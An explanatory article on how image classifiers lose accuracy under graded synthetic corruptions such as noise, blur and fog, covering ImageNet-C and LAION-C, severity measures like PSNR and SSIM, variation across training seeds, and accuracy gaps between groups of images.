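# Image classifiers under graded corruptions, and the gaps between groups that appear at higher severity

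## Background: clean test accuracy and what it leaves out

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "toucan" or "pelican", or "tumour" or "no tumour". Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of labels it gets right, on good-quality test pictures. Pictures in daily use are often worse because of camera shake, fog or file compression, so researchers also degrade copies of the test pictures to several set levels and measure how accuracy falls as the degradation increases. Some measure the fall separately for different kinds of people or objects, because a classifier can be equally accurate for two groups on clean images but much less accurate for one of them on blurred images.

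### Training and the ordinary test

Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions that turn pixels into a score for each label using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training starts from random weights. The training program takes a small batch of labelled images, computes how far the network's scores are from the right answers, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection many times, usually in a new random order each time. A number called the random seed fixes the starting weights and the shuffling, so two runs with different seeds produce different networks from the same data and training procedure.

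Developers keep some labelled images out of training and use them as a test set. In the standard arrangement the training and test images come from one source, or distribution, written $D$. If $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label, then clean accuracy is

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x)=y\big),$$

and the share of correct answers on the test set is an estimate of it. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

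Clean test accuracy estimates how accurate a classifier will be on new images from the test distribution $D$, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy on other images. Training favours any pattern that predicts the label in $D$. For example, one network might separate dog breeds by coat texture and another by the outline of the head. The two could be equally accurate on sharp photographs, but blur removes texture well before it removes outline, so they would differ on blurred ones. A test set of sharp photographs would not reveal this difference.

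A classifier's accuracy on clean images does not show which corruptions will reduce it most, and the falls can be very large. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network. On average, the copies labelled 75.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. At the highest of five severity levels, accuracy fell to 60.7% after a change of brightness, 19.7% after pixelation, 10.0% under motion blur and 9.1% after a change of contrast.

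Clean accuracy separates weak models from strong ones, but it is a poorer guide to how much accuracy a given model will lose on corrupted images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models and found that, for models with no special robustness training, clean accuracy almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a newly collected test set of the same kind. In the tests reported in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), AlexNet, an early network, had a clean error of 43.5%, against 23.9% for ResNet-50. Yet the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images, averaged over the types of corruption, was about 5% larger for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet, partly because a network with higher clean accuracy has more accuracy to lose.

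These are old networks, and newer ones cope far better with ordinary noise and blur, partly because their training data included both. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that image collections gathered from the web already contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures, and they devised six artificial distortions that such collections are unlikely to contain. In a simplified task with 16 classes, one large network scored 99.8% on clean photographs but 24.6% when small image patches were pasted over them as "stickers". The best models in the study still matched or beat the best human observers. Familiar corruptions can also still lower scores. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine recent open models that answer questions about pictures. Mild glass blur, which imitates looking through frosted glass, lowered their scores on one benchmark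 by an average of 8.1 percentage points, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered them by only 1.6.

### Corruption robustness and two neighbouring ideas

A corruption is a change to an image, such as noise or blur, that nobody has fitted to the particular classifier and that should leave the correct label as it was. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed to compute, next to clean accuracy, a classifier's corruption robustness:

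$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part is accuracy after one corruption $c$ has altered every image. The outer part, $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}$, averages that accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions, and each corruption should be weighted by how often it occurs in the world.

The weights affect the average considerably. With equal weights, the four ResNet-50 figures for brightness, pixelation, motion blur and contrast average 25%. If 70% of degraded images had only a brightness problem and the other three corruptions shared the rest equally, the average for the same networks would be 46%. Real frequencies are seldom known, so the choice of $C$ and its weights is largely a convention.

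Adversarial robustness is a different quantity, although many authors have used the bare word "robustness" for it. Here someone looks for the small change that does the most harm to this particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a pattern added to the pixels and $b$ a small limit on its size. In practice the attacker usually picks a new $\delta$ for each image. Corruption robustness is thus an average over changes made without regard to the classifier, some of them drastic, while adversarial robustness is the worst case over tiny changes designed to defeat it. Success at one need not bring success at the other. Adversarial logit pairing, a training method intended as a defence against attacks, failed in that role when other researchers attacked it. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's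 tests it still cut by 41% the rate at which a network changed its answer under slight everyday disturbances such as small movements of the picture.

The third idea is natural distribution shift, where the images are unedited but come from a different camera, place or population. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with such shifts. In one, a network that looks for tumours in tissue slides was right 93.2% of the time on new slides from the hospitals that had supplied its training data and 70.3% of the time on slides from another hospital. This gap is much larger than the five or six points by which results varied between training runs.

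It would be convenient if robustness to corruptions carried over to shifts like these. Taori and colleagues looked for such a link and found little or none. They first had to deal with a confusion about what counts as robust. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% on a shifted test set and another from 90% to 76%. The second ends a point higher and has lost nearly three times as much. They therefore defined effective robustness as

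$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard score reach. Measured in this way, robustness to edited images was at best a weak predictor of robustness to naturally different ones. A good result on a corruption test is therefore poor evidence that a classifier will work in a new hospital.

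The two tumour figures come from different slides, and the new hospital's slides may be harder to read, a problem that Koh and colleagues discuss at length. A corruption test instead uses the same photographs with the same labels at every severity, so differences in the pictures' content cannot explain a fall in accuracy.

### Groups, and a notation for them

A group is a subset of test images that share an attribute, such as the age or skin type of the person shown, the kind of lesion, or the object class. Accuracy can differ widely between groups, and the overall accuracy does not show this. Koh and colleagues describe a network that classifies land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

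Let $A_g(c,s)$ stand for accuracy on group $g$ under corruption type $c$ (fog, for instance, or JPEG compression) at severity level $s$. If the group has $n_g$ test images and $c_s$ is the corruption at that level, then

$$A_g(c,s)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}\big[f(c_s(x_i))=y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Level 0 is the clean image, so $A_g(c,0)$ is the group's clean accuracy whatever the corruption type, and most benchmarks then use levels 1 to 5. Saxena and colleagues write accuracy by corruption and level in much the same way; the subscript $g$ is the only addition.

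Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share $w_g$ of the test set, provided that every image belongs to exactly one group:

$$A(c,s)=\sum_g w_g\,A_g(c,s).$$

A hypothetical example shows how little a small group affects this sum. Suppose group $a$ makes up nine tenths of the images and group $b$ one tenth, and the classifier is right on 90% of each group's clean images. At level 3 of some blur, it is right on 86% of $a$ and 50% of $b$. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 82.4%, which looks like a moderate loss, even though accuracy on group $b$ has fallen by 40 percentage points.

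### Stress tests

A stress test evaluates a model on inputs chosen to expose failures that an ordinary test set does not show. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds. A stratified evaluation divides an existing test set by some attribute and compares the scores of the parts. A shifted evaluation uses test images whose distribution differs from the training distribution in a specific way, such as having noise added to every image. In a contrastive evaluation, the tester alters a single image in ways that should not affect the label and checks whether the model's output changes.

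A graded corruption test with results broken down by group combines stratified and shifted evaluation. It can also be used for contrastive evaluation, since each image appears at every severity level and a tester can find the lowest level at which the classifier mislabels it.

D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests to study what they call underspecification, which occurs when a training procedure can produce many different classifiers that do about equally well on ordinary held-out data. These classifiers fail in different ways outside the laboratory, and their ordinary test scores are too similar to use for choosing among them. The more familiar explanation for such failures is a flaw in the training data. Some skin-lesion classifiers, for instance, learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots, and every network trained on those pictures should fail in roughly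 the same way.

In their main image experiment, they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a much larger network that other researchers had already trained on some 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and starting values. They then tested all the networks on images corrupted at level 5, the highest severity.

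| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness, level 5 | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelation, level 5 | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast, level 5 | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 have nearly the same accuracy on clean images, but the standard deviation of their accuracy is more than twenty times as large on pixelated ones. If accuracy on pixelated images is roughly normally distributed across the copies, about one copy in twenty scores below 15% or above 24.5%. Chance in the choice of test images cannot explain this spread, because with ImageNet's 50,000 test images it would contribute only about 0.2 percentage points. A developer could not have picked out the better copies in advance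 from their clean accuracy, which showed no clear correlation with accuracy under any of the corruptions. BiT does better in every row, but its copies' accuracy still varies far more on low-contrast images than on clean ones. The increase in spread depends on the corruption and is slight for brightness.

Two medical experiments in the same work bear more directly on gaps between groups. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier differed in how evenly they performed across patients' skin types. The evidence for the second result is thin, because when D'Amour and colleagues checked whether small samples could explain the extra variation, only one of the four skin types they examined, type IV, stood out (p = 0.03, 798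 images), and they called the result exploratory.

Later work supports and refines the main finding. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 copies of a smaller network, ResNet-18, on ImageNet. Their clean scores had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, but most of that was luck with the particular test images, and Jordan estimated the true differences in quality at 0.034 points. On three naturally shifted test sets, one of them sketches, the true differences were between 0.18 and 0.26 points. This effect is smaller than the one for pixelation, and none of the three sets consists of corrupted photographs, so the support is indirect.

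The most relevant follow-up on groups is *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023). Across 50 training runs on census data, the gap between women and men varied widely while overall performance hardly changed. Most of the variation came from the order of the training examples, and predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to work out how much more evidence medical imaging researchers need to call one model better than another once they allow for the seed. Keeping the model with the best seed does not solve the problem, because networks with a lucky seed on one test set could lose their advantage on a second, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). That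 paper studies provable resistance to tiny changes, which is closer to adversarial robustness than to robustness to noise or fog.

These studies did not measure how accuracy differs between groups on degraded images. D'Amour and colleagues tested degraded photographs and compared groups only on skin images that had not been degraded. Ganesh and colleagues also measured gaps between groups on unaltered data. Filling this gap requires measuring $A_g(c,s)$, the accuracy for each group at each severity level. What would these measurements show that clean accuracy cannot?

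## What counts as a corruption

Measuring $A_g(c,s)$ requires a list of corruption types, and most researchers take theirs from ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It contains 3.75 million corrupted images, made by applying 15 types at five severity levels each to 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The types fall into four families. The methods and settings below follow the code in YAMLE, a software library that reproduces the original program with small changes, mainly to motion blur.

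| Family | Type | What it imitates | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Grain in low light | Adds a random amount to every pixel value |
| Noise | Shot noise | The uneven arrival of light particles | Replaces each value with a random count that is higher, on average, for brighter pixels |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | Sets a random share of values to the minimum or maximum |
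| Blur | Defocus blur | A lens out of focus | Averages the pixels in a disc around each point |
| Blur | Frosted glass blur | A frosted window | Swaps pixels with near neighbours and blurs the result |
| Blur | Motion blur | A fast-moving camera | Averages pixels along a line at a random angle |
| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera rushing towards the object | Averages copies of the picture at rising magnification |
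| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | Whitens the picture and adds streaked flakes |
| Weather | Frost | Ice on a lens or window | Blends in part of a photograph of frost |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | Adds a random cloud pattern and compresses the range of values |
| Weather | Brightness | Stronger daylight | Raises the brightness of every pixel |
| Digital | Contrast | Flat lighting | Moves every pixel towards the picture's average colour |
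| Digital | Elastic distortion | No stated cause | Stretches or contracts small regions |
| Digital | Pixelation | An enlarged low-resolution picture | Shrinks the picture and enlarges it again |
| Digital | JPEG compression | A heavily compressed file | Saves the picture at low quality |

### Gaussian noise, defocus blur and fog

For Gaussian noise, the program first rescales every pixel value to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (full intensity). It then computes

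$$x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a fresh random number for each pixel and each colour channel, and "clip" cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. The standard deviation $\sigma$ rises from 0.08 at level 1 to 0.38 at level 5. At level 1 a mid-grey value of 0.5 usually moves by less than 0.1. At level 5 nearly one mid-grey value in five lands on exactly 0 or 1.

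Defocus blur involves no chance at all. A lens that is out of focus spreads each point of light into a small disc, and the program imitates this by replacing each pixel with an average over a disc of radius $r$:

$$x'(p)=\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{\|q\|\le r}x(p+q),$$

where $N_r$ is the number of pixels in the disc. (The code also softens the rim slightly.) The radius grows from 3 pixels at level 1 to 10 at level 5, so each new pixel averages 29 old ones at the mildest setting and 317 at the strongest. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the largest disc covers more than nine per cent of the width. Fur and feathers blend into flat colour, while the outline of a large animal survives.

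Fog needs a random pattern that looks like cloud, and the program draws one with the diamond-square algorithm. It starts with a square that has values only at its corners. It sets the centre to the average of the corners plus a random amount, fills in the midpoint of each side in a similar way, and then has four smaller squares on which to repeat the procedure. The random amounts shrink at every round, which produces broad banks of cloud with finer wisps inside them. If $h$ is the finished pattern, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $M$ is the highest value in the picture, then

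$$x'=(x+a\,h)\,\frac{M}{M+a}.$$

The strength $a$ goes from 1.5 at level 1 to 3 at level 5. With $M=1$, the last factor is 0.4 at level 1 and 0.25 at level 5, so even the mildest fog removes 60% of the photograph's own contrast. The pattern also does not depend on distance, whereas real fog hides a far car more than a near one.

### Random draws, saved files and the rule on training

Fog varies between photographs even at the same intensity, and Hendrycks and Dietterich built such variation into each corruption type where they could. Each image gets its own fog pattern, motion-blur angle or patch of frost. Two laboratories that run the code separately will therefore test on slightly different images. The version for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, fixes the random draws so that anyone who regenerates the images gets the same ones.

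Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved every picture in the published files as a lightly compressed JPEG, so an image with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. People can hardly see the difference, but it can greatly affect a network's accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes a network trained with added Gaussian noise that correctly classified 57% of pictures with level 5 Gaussian noise when they weren't first saved as JPEGs, but only 10% of the published versions. A gap between two groups on the published files might come from the noise, the compression or both, so a report should state which version it used.

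Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how classifiers cope with corruptions they have not met before, as people cope with a new photo filter. In a 2018 draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, they ruled out training on any of the 75 combinations of type and level. The 2019 version discourages the practice and asks researchers to state clearly whether they followed it, but allows training with other distortions, such as uniform noise. For tuning a method before the final test, they supplied four extra types, one for each family:

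- speckle noise, which is stronger on bright pixels;
- Gaussian blur, a weighted average in which nearer pixels count for more;
- spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens;
- saturation, which makes colours stronger or weaker.

It is hard to draw a line between distortions that are permitted in training and those that are not. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) therefore reports two scores for a ResNet-50 trained with added noise. Its accuracy on all of ImageNet-C was 51.1%, against 39.2% for the ordinary network. When the noise corruptions were left out of the test, the accuracies were 47.7% and 42.3%, so the gain fell from 11.9 percentage points to 5.4.

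### Three conditions and some hard cases

A corruption is a change to an image that leaves the correct label the same and is not tailored to a particular classifier. If the test is meant to predict how well a classifier will perform in use, the corruption must also be one that could affect the images it will receive. For example, snow is a reasonable corruption for road-camera images but not for chest X-rays.

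A corruption can make an image's label doubtful just by being strong. The experiments in *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering the internal representations of image models, leave out level 5 of ImageNet-C because it often hides the object. Whether the original label still applies also depends on what the labels are.

A slightly distorted photograph of a dog should still be labelled "dog", but elastic distortion may change the correct label for a photograph of a mole, because doctors treat an irregular border as a warning sign. From level 3 upwards, the program shifts neighbouring pixels by different small amounts, which can make a smooth border ragged. If a classifier then changes its answer from "harmless" to "suspicious", the new answer may be correct for the altered picture.

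When a corruption hides most of an object, the hidden share is a poor guide to whether a classifier can recover the label. At the top level of the sticker distortion in LAION-C, the 2025 benchmark of artificial distortions, small patches hide about 92% of the object. To find out how much usable information was left, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large network on images with the same distortions. It still classified only 14.3% of the top-level sticker images correctly, compared with 6.25% for guessing among 16 classes. When geometric shapes hid about 93% of the object, the same network was right 73.7% of the time. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the object is still recognisable. Li and colleagues suspect that models rely on what remains of the background, so a network might answer "boat" because the image contains water.

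A change of brightness on a skin photograph is the most awkward case for comparing groups. At level 5, the program adds 0.5 to each pixel's brightness, capped at 1, and leaves hue and saturation unchanged. Suppose a patient's skin has a brightness of 0.85 and a mole on it 0.55. Both become 1, which erases the difference in darkness that helps a doctor judge the mole. On darker skin with a brightness of 0.45 and a mole at 0.25, the values become 0.95 and 0.75, so the difference remains. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any picture, so one setting can destroy diagnostic information in one group's photographs and preserve it in another's. A gap in accuracy at that level would partly reflect this difference between the pictures. Asking doctors to label a sample of corrupted images from each group, without showing them the originals, would reveal the problem.

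### Whether the corruptions are still new

Researchers can only be sure of following the rule against training on the test corruptions if they know what the training images contain, and they don't know this when the images are billions of pictures from the web. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images, and easily found pictures resembling those in ImageNet-C. A model trained on such a collection may do well on blur because it has learned from blurred pictures, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar corruption.

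*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) offers indirect support by comparing networks trained on real photographs with networks trained on computer-generated images, which lack the usual flaws. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on photographs fell from 80.1% on clean images to 56.3% under shot noise, keeping 70% of its accuracy. Its counterpart trained on generated images fell from 42.9% to 5.1%, keeping 12%. However, generated images differ from photographs in many other respects, and the second network was already much less accurate on clean images.

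Li and colleagues built LAION-C to restore the element of surprise. Its six distortions are:

- mosaic, which rebuilds the picture from tiles that are themselves small pictures of matching colour;
- glitched, which shifts blocks of the image sideways and separates the colour channels;
- vertical lines, which redraws the picture as short bent strokes;
- geometric shapes, which covers it with up to 1,000 circles, squares and stars;
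- stickers, which scatters up to 1,200 patches from other photographs over it;
- luminance checkerboard, which lightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid.

Each distortion in LAION-C has five levels. Li and colleagues set the strengths so that either people or ViT-B, a mid-sized network, would do no better than chance at the highest level. They merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and chair, and chose 273 photographs for each broad class, making 131,040 distorted images in all. To check novelty, they measured the distance between each benchmark's images and LAION's in a trained network's feature space. It was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

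The study tested 58 vision models on the images, and the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of them. Nineteen students also took the test in a darkened booth, completing 11,400 trials in total. In each trial, a student saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severity levels.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
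|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The network EVA-G averaged 67.5% over all six distortions, while the best human scores averaged 55.2%. GPT-4o reached 54.1% and an ordinary ResNet-50 19.9%. People still led on mosaics and on the strongest vertical lines. The models' overall lead is more striking because Li and colleagues had picked distortions that gave models trouble in early trials. It does not mean that models recognize objects the way people do, and the two often made mistakes on different images. Background clues may help explain the models' 41-point lead on geometric shapes, which hide most of the object, but are less likely to explain their 35-point lead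 on the luminance checkerboard, which hides nothing.

The older corruptions can still reduce accuracy, even though they are familiar. The models in Li and colleagues' comparison mostly averaged around 60% or more on ImageNet-C, and their accuracy fell only slowly as the level rose. But *SwordBench* shows a visible loss for CLIP, a widely used model trained on web images with captions, from level 3 under Gaussian noise and from level 4 under shot noise. More training data does not reliably solve the problem. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measured how often a change to the image turned a right answer into a wrong one, averaged over six kinds of change, including ImageNet-C. Ten times as much training data was associated with a failure rate only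 about 3 percentage points lower. The best model, a version of DINOv2 trained on a carefully selected collection, failed 10.3% of the time, and models trained on roughly 155 times as much data came close to that rate but did not beat it.

Whether a corruption needs to be new to the model depends on what the tester wants to know. Testing how a model handles corruptions it wasn't trained on requires something like LAION-C, whose distortions are deliberately implausible. But a clinic that receives blurred photographs from patients' phones needs to know how accurate its classifier is on them for each group of patients, whether or not the training data contained blur. A familiar corruption is a good test for the clinic as long as it resembles the blur in those photographs.

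### Whether synthetic damage predicts real damage

That proviso is open to challenge. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) presents 8,900 photographs that blind people took with their phones to ask sighted helpers what was in front of them. Paid workers marked which of 200 ImageNet categories each picture showed. Earlier work had labelled the quality of 7,147 of the photographs, and 5,193 of those had at least one flaw. Poor framing was the most common, with 3,755 cases, followed by blur (2,528) and rotation (1,112). Excessive brightness, darkness and obstruction each affected fewer than 350. ImageNet-C contains neither bad framing nor rotation, so a developer who relied on it would miss the most common flaw in these users' photographs.

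Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 classifiers on the photographs. Accuracy was typically about 10 percentage points lower on flawed pictures than on clean ones. The typical loss was 6 points for blur, 7.5 for framing, 14.6 for rotation and 17.5 for obstruction, though the last figure rests on only 169 images. They also compared the accuracy of 90 models on the real photographs with their accuracy on ImageNet-C. For each extra point on ImageNet-C's blurred images, a model gained on average only 0.42 points on photographs with real blur. The gain was 0.69 points for bright images and 0.56 for all flawed ones. Training on more data gave an advantage on the real pictures, but methods designed to improve robustness did not. Taori and colleagues had found much the same for other natural shifts. On several of them, only larger and more varied training data helped.

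A slope below 1 means that progress on the benchmark overstates progress on real photographs, though models could still rank in the same order on both. The blind photographers' pictures also show different objects in different settings, which confounds the comparison, and nobody knows which ImageNet-C level their blur corresponds to.

Evidence from driving scenes is more favourable. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They scored a range of networks on street scenes with the 15 synthetic corruptions and on real photographs of similar scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. They used only level 3 of the synthetic corruptions because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. The average score over the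 synthetic types had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on the real photographs, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones when comparing models, with exceptions for particular types. Some exceptions are easy to understand, since the brightness corruption only makes pictures lighter, which makes it an odd proxy for night, and the synthetic fog ignores distance. The high average correlation also calls for some caution, because a network that is better on clean scenes will tend to be better on every kind of damaged scene. Taori and colleagues removed that effect before looking for a link, which may partly explain why the two papers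 disagree.

This evidence suggests that a model's average result over many synthetic corruption types is a fair guide to which of two models will perform better in bad conditions, at least on street scenes. A result for one synthetic type is a much less reliable guide to performance under the real weather or camera fault of the same name. None of these comparisons separated the results by group, so it is unknown whether a gap under synthetic blur is the same size under real blur. Real photographs alone cannot easily answer this, because if one group's pictures come from older phones or darker rooms, their blur will be stronger. A tester would need a way to compare blur strength between groups before attributing a gap to the classifier.

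## What a severity level measures

A severity level is a label for a setting, not a measure of strength. For level 3, the ImageNet-C program looks up the values stored under that number, such as a noise strength or a blur radius, and applies them to every picture. Other researchers store different values, or more of them. *ConwayNet* (2026), which tests networks on noisy images, keeps ImageNet-C's five settings for Gaussian noise and adds four stronger ones, so level 5 is the highest level in ImageNet-C but only the midpoint of ConwayNet's nine.

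### PSNR and SSIM

To find out how strong a level is, a tester can compare the corrupted picture with the original. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). If a picture has $N$ pixel values $x_i$, the corruption turns them into $x'_i$, and $M$ is the highest value a pixel can have, then

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2,\qquad \mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

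Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels (dB). Higher values mean milder damage, and a drop of 10 dB means ten times the mean squared error. For pixels between 0 and 1, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$ before clipping, so its PSNR is $-20\log_{10}\sigma$.

Two papers also measure PSNR on real pictures. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) applies the corruptions to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 pictures from the published ImageNet-C files.

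| Level | $\sigma$ | PSNR by the formula | PSNR, COCO | PSNR, ImageNet-C files | SSIM, ImageNet-C files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 21.9 dB | 22.3 dB | 24.5 dB | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 18.4 dB | 19.0 dB | 21.4 dB | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 14.9 dB | 15.8 dB | 18.4 dB | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 11.7 dB | 13.1 dB | 15.8 dB | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 8.4 dB | 10.6 dB | 13.4 dB | 0.17 |

Under the formula, each level has slightly more than twice the squared error of the level before. PSNR on the COCO images is higher than the formula gives because clipping cuts off the largest errors, and the difference grows with the noise. The ImageNet-C files have a higher PSNR still, probably because saving them as JPEGs smoothed away some of the noise. They are therefore closer to the originals by this measure, yet *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that networks do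 significantly worse on them than on freshly corrupted images.

The last column gives the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two pictures in small windows. For one window,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1)(2\,\mathrm{cov}_{xx'}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1)(\mathrm{var}_x+\mathrm{var}_{x'}+C_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean pixel value, var the variance and cov the covariance between the original window and the corrupted one. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. The score for the picture is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

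SSIM accounts for how much image detail the corruption hides. Suppose level 1 noise falls on a patch of fur whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.1, and on a patch of plain sky where it is 0.02. PSNR is the same for both patches, but with the usual constants SSIM is about 0.77 for the fur and 0.21 for the sky, because the noise is much larger than the sky's original variation. Adding 0.08 to every pixel gives the same PSNR as level 1 noise but hides no detail, and SSIM in a mid-grey window stays near 0.99.

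SSIM figures from different papers are not always comparable. For Gaussian noise at level 5, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 0.17, while Becker and colleagues report an average of 0.93. The choice of photographs can hardly explain so large a difference, so the two teams probably computed SSIM with different windows or constants.

### Uneven steps and unequal types

The levels for Gaussian noise are unusually regular. Becker and colleagues' measurements for some other types, in decibels, show much less order:

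| Corruption type | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Spatter | 38.7 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Saturation | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

Spatter loses 14 dB of PSNR between levels 1 and 2 and about 2 dB between levels 2 and 3. Fog loses only about 2 dB over the whole scale. For saturation, PSNR rises at level 3 because the first two levels make colours paler and the other three make them stronger. Elastic distortion has its lowest PSNR at levels 1 and 2, where the program mostly shifts and slants large parts of the picture. This puts many pixels out of line with the original but leaves the object easy to recognise, so the low values are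 at least partly due to a flaw in PSNR as a measure of severity.

Severity levels are even less comparable between corruption types. The strongest JPEG compression is more than 10 dB milder than the weakest fog. Levels can differ even when two corruptions share a name. Becker and colleagues found that the five levels of "Gaussian blur" in ImageNet-C did not match the five in a program from research on image quality.

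PSNR cannot put the corruption types on a common scale of difficulty. The copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues tested were about three times as accurate under level 5 brightness as under level 5 pixelation, even though brightness has a much lower PSNR at that level on COCO (9.4 dB, compared with 23.5 dB for pixelation), which indicates a larger change to the image. Becker and colleagues say their figures describe how much an image has changed, and warn against reading them as the difficulty of a task.

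"Accuracy at level 3" is therefore meaningful only with the corruption type and the program that produced it. If the gap between groups is 5 points under level 3 fog and 15 points under level 3 noise, the noise may have been stronger, so these results do not show that noise is the more unfair corruption.

### How researchers set the levels

Many researchers choose settings by eye. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) uses Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 as "mild", "moderate" and "strong", chosen after preliminary trials to look about as bad as its other corruptions. The strong setting is well beyond ImageNet-C's level 5. Severity scales also differ in their aims. *DistortBench* (2026) is designed to have steps that a viewer can tell apart, ending at "clearly visible", whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a range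 "from negligible to pulverizing".

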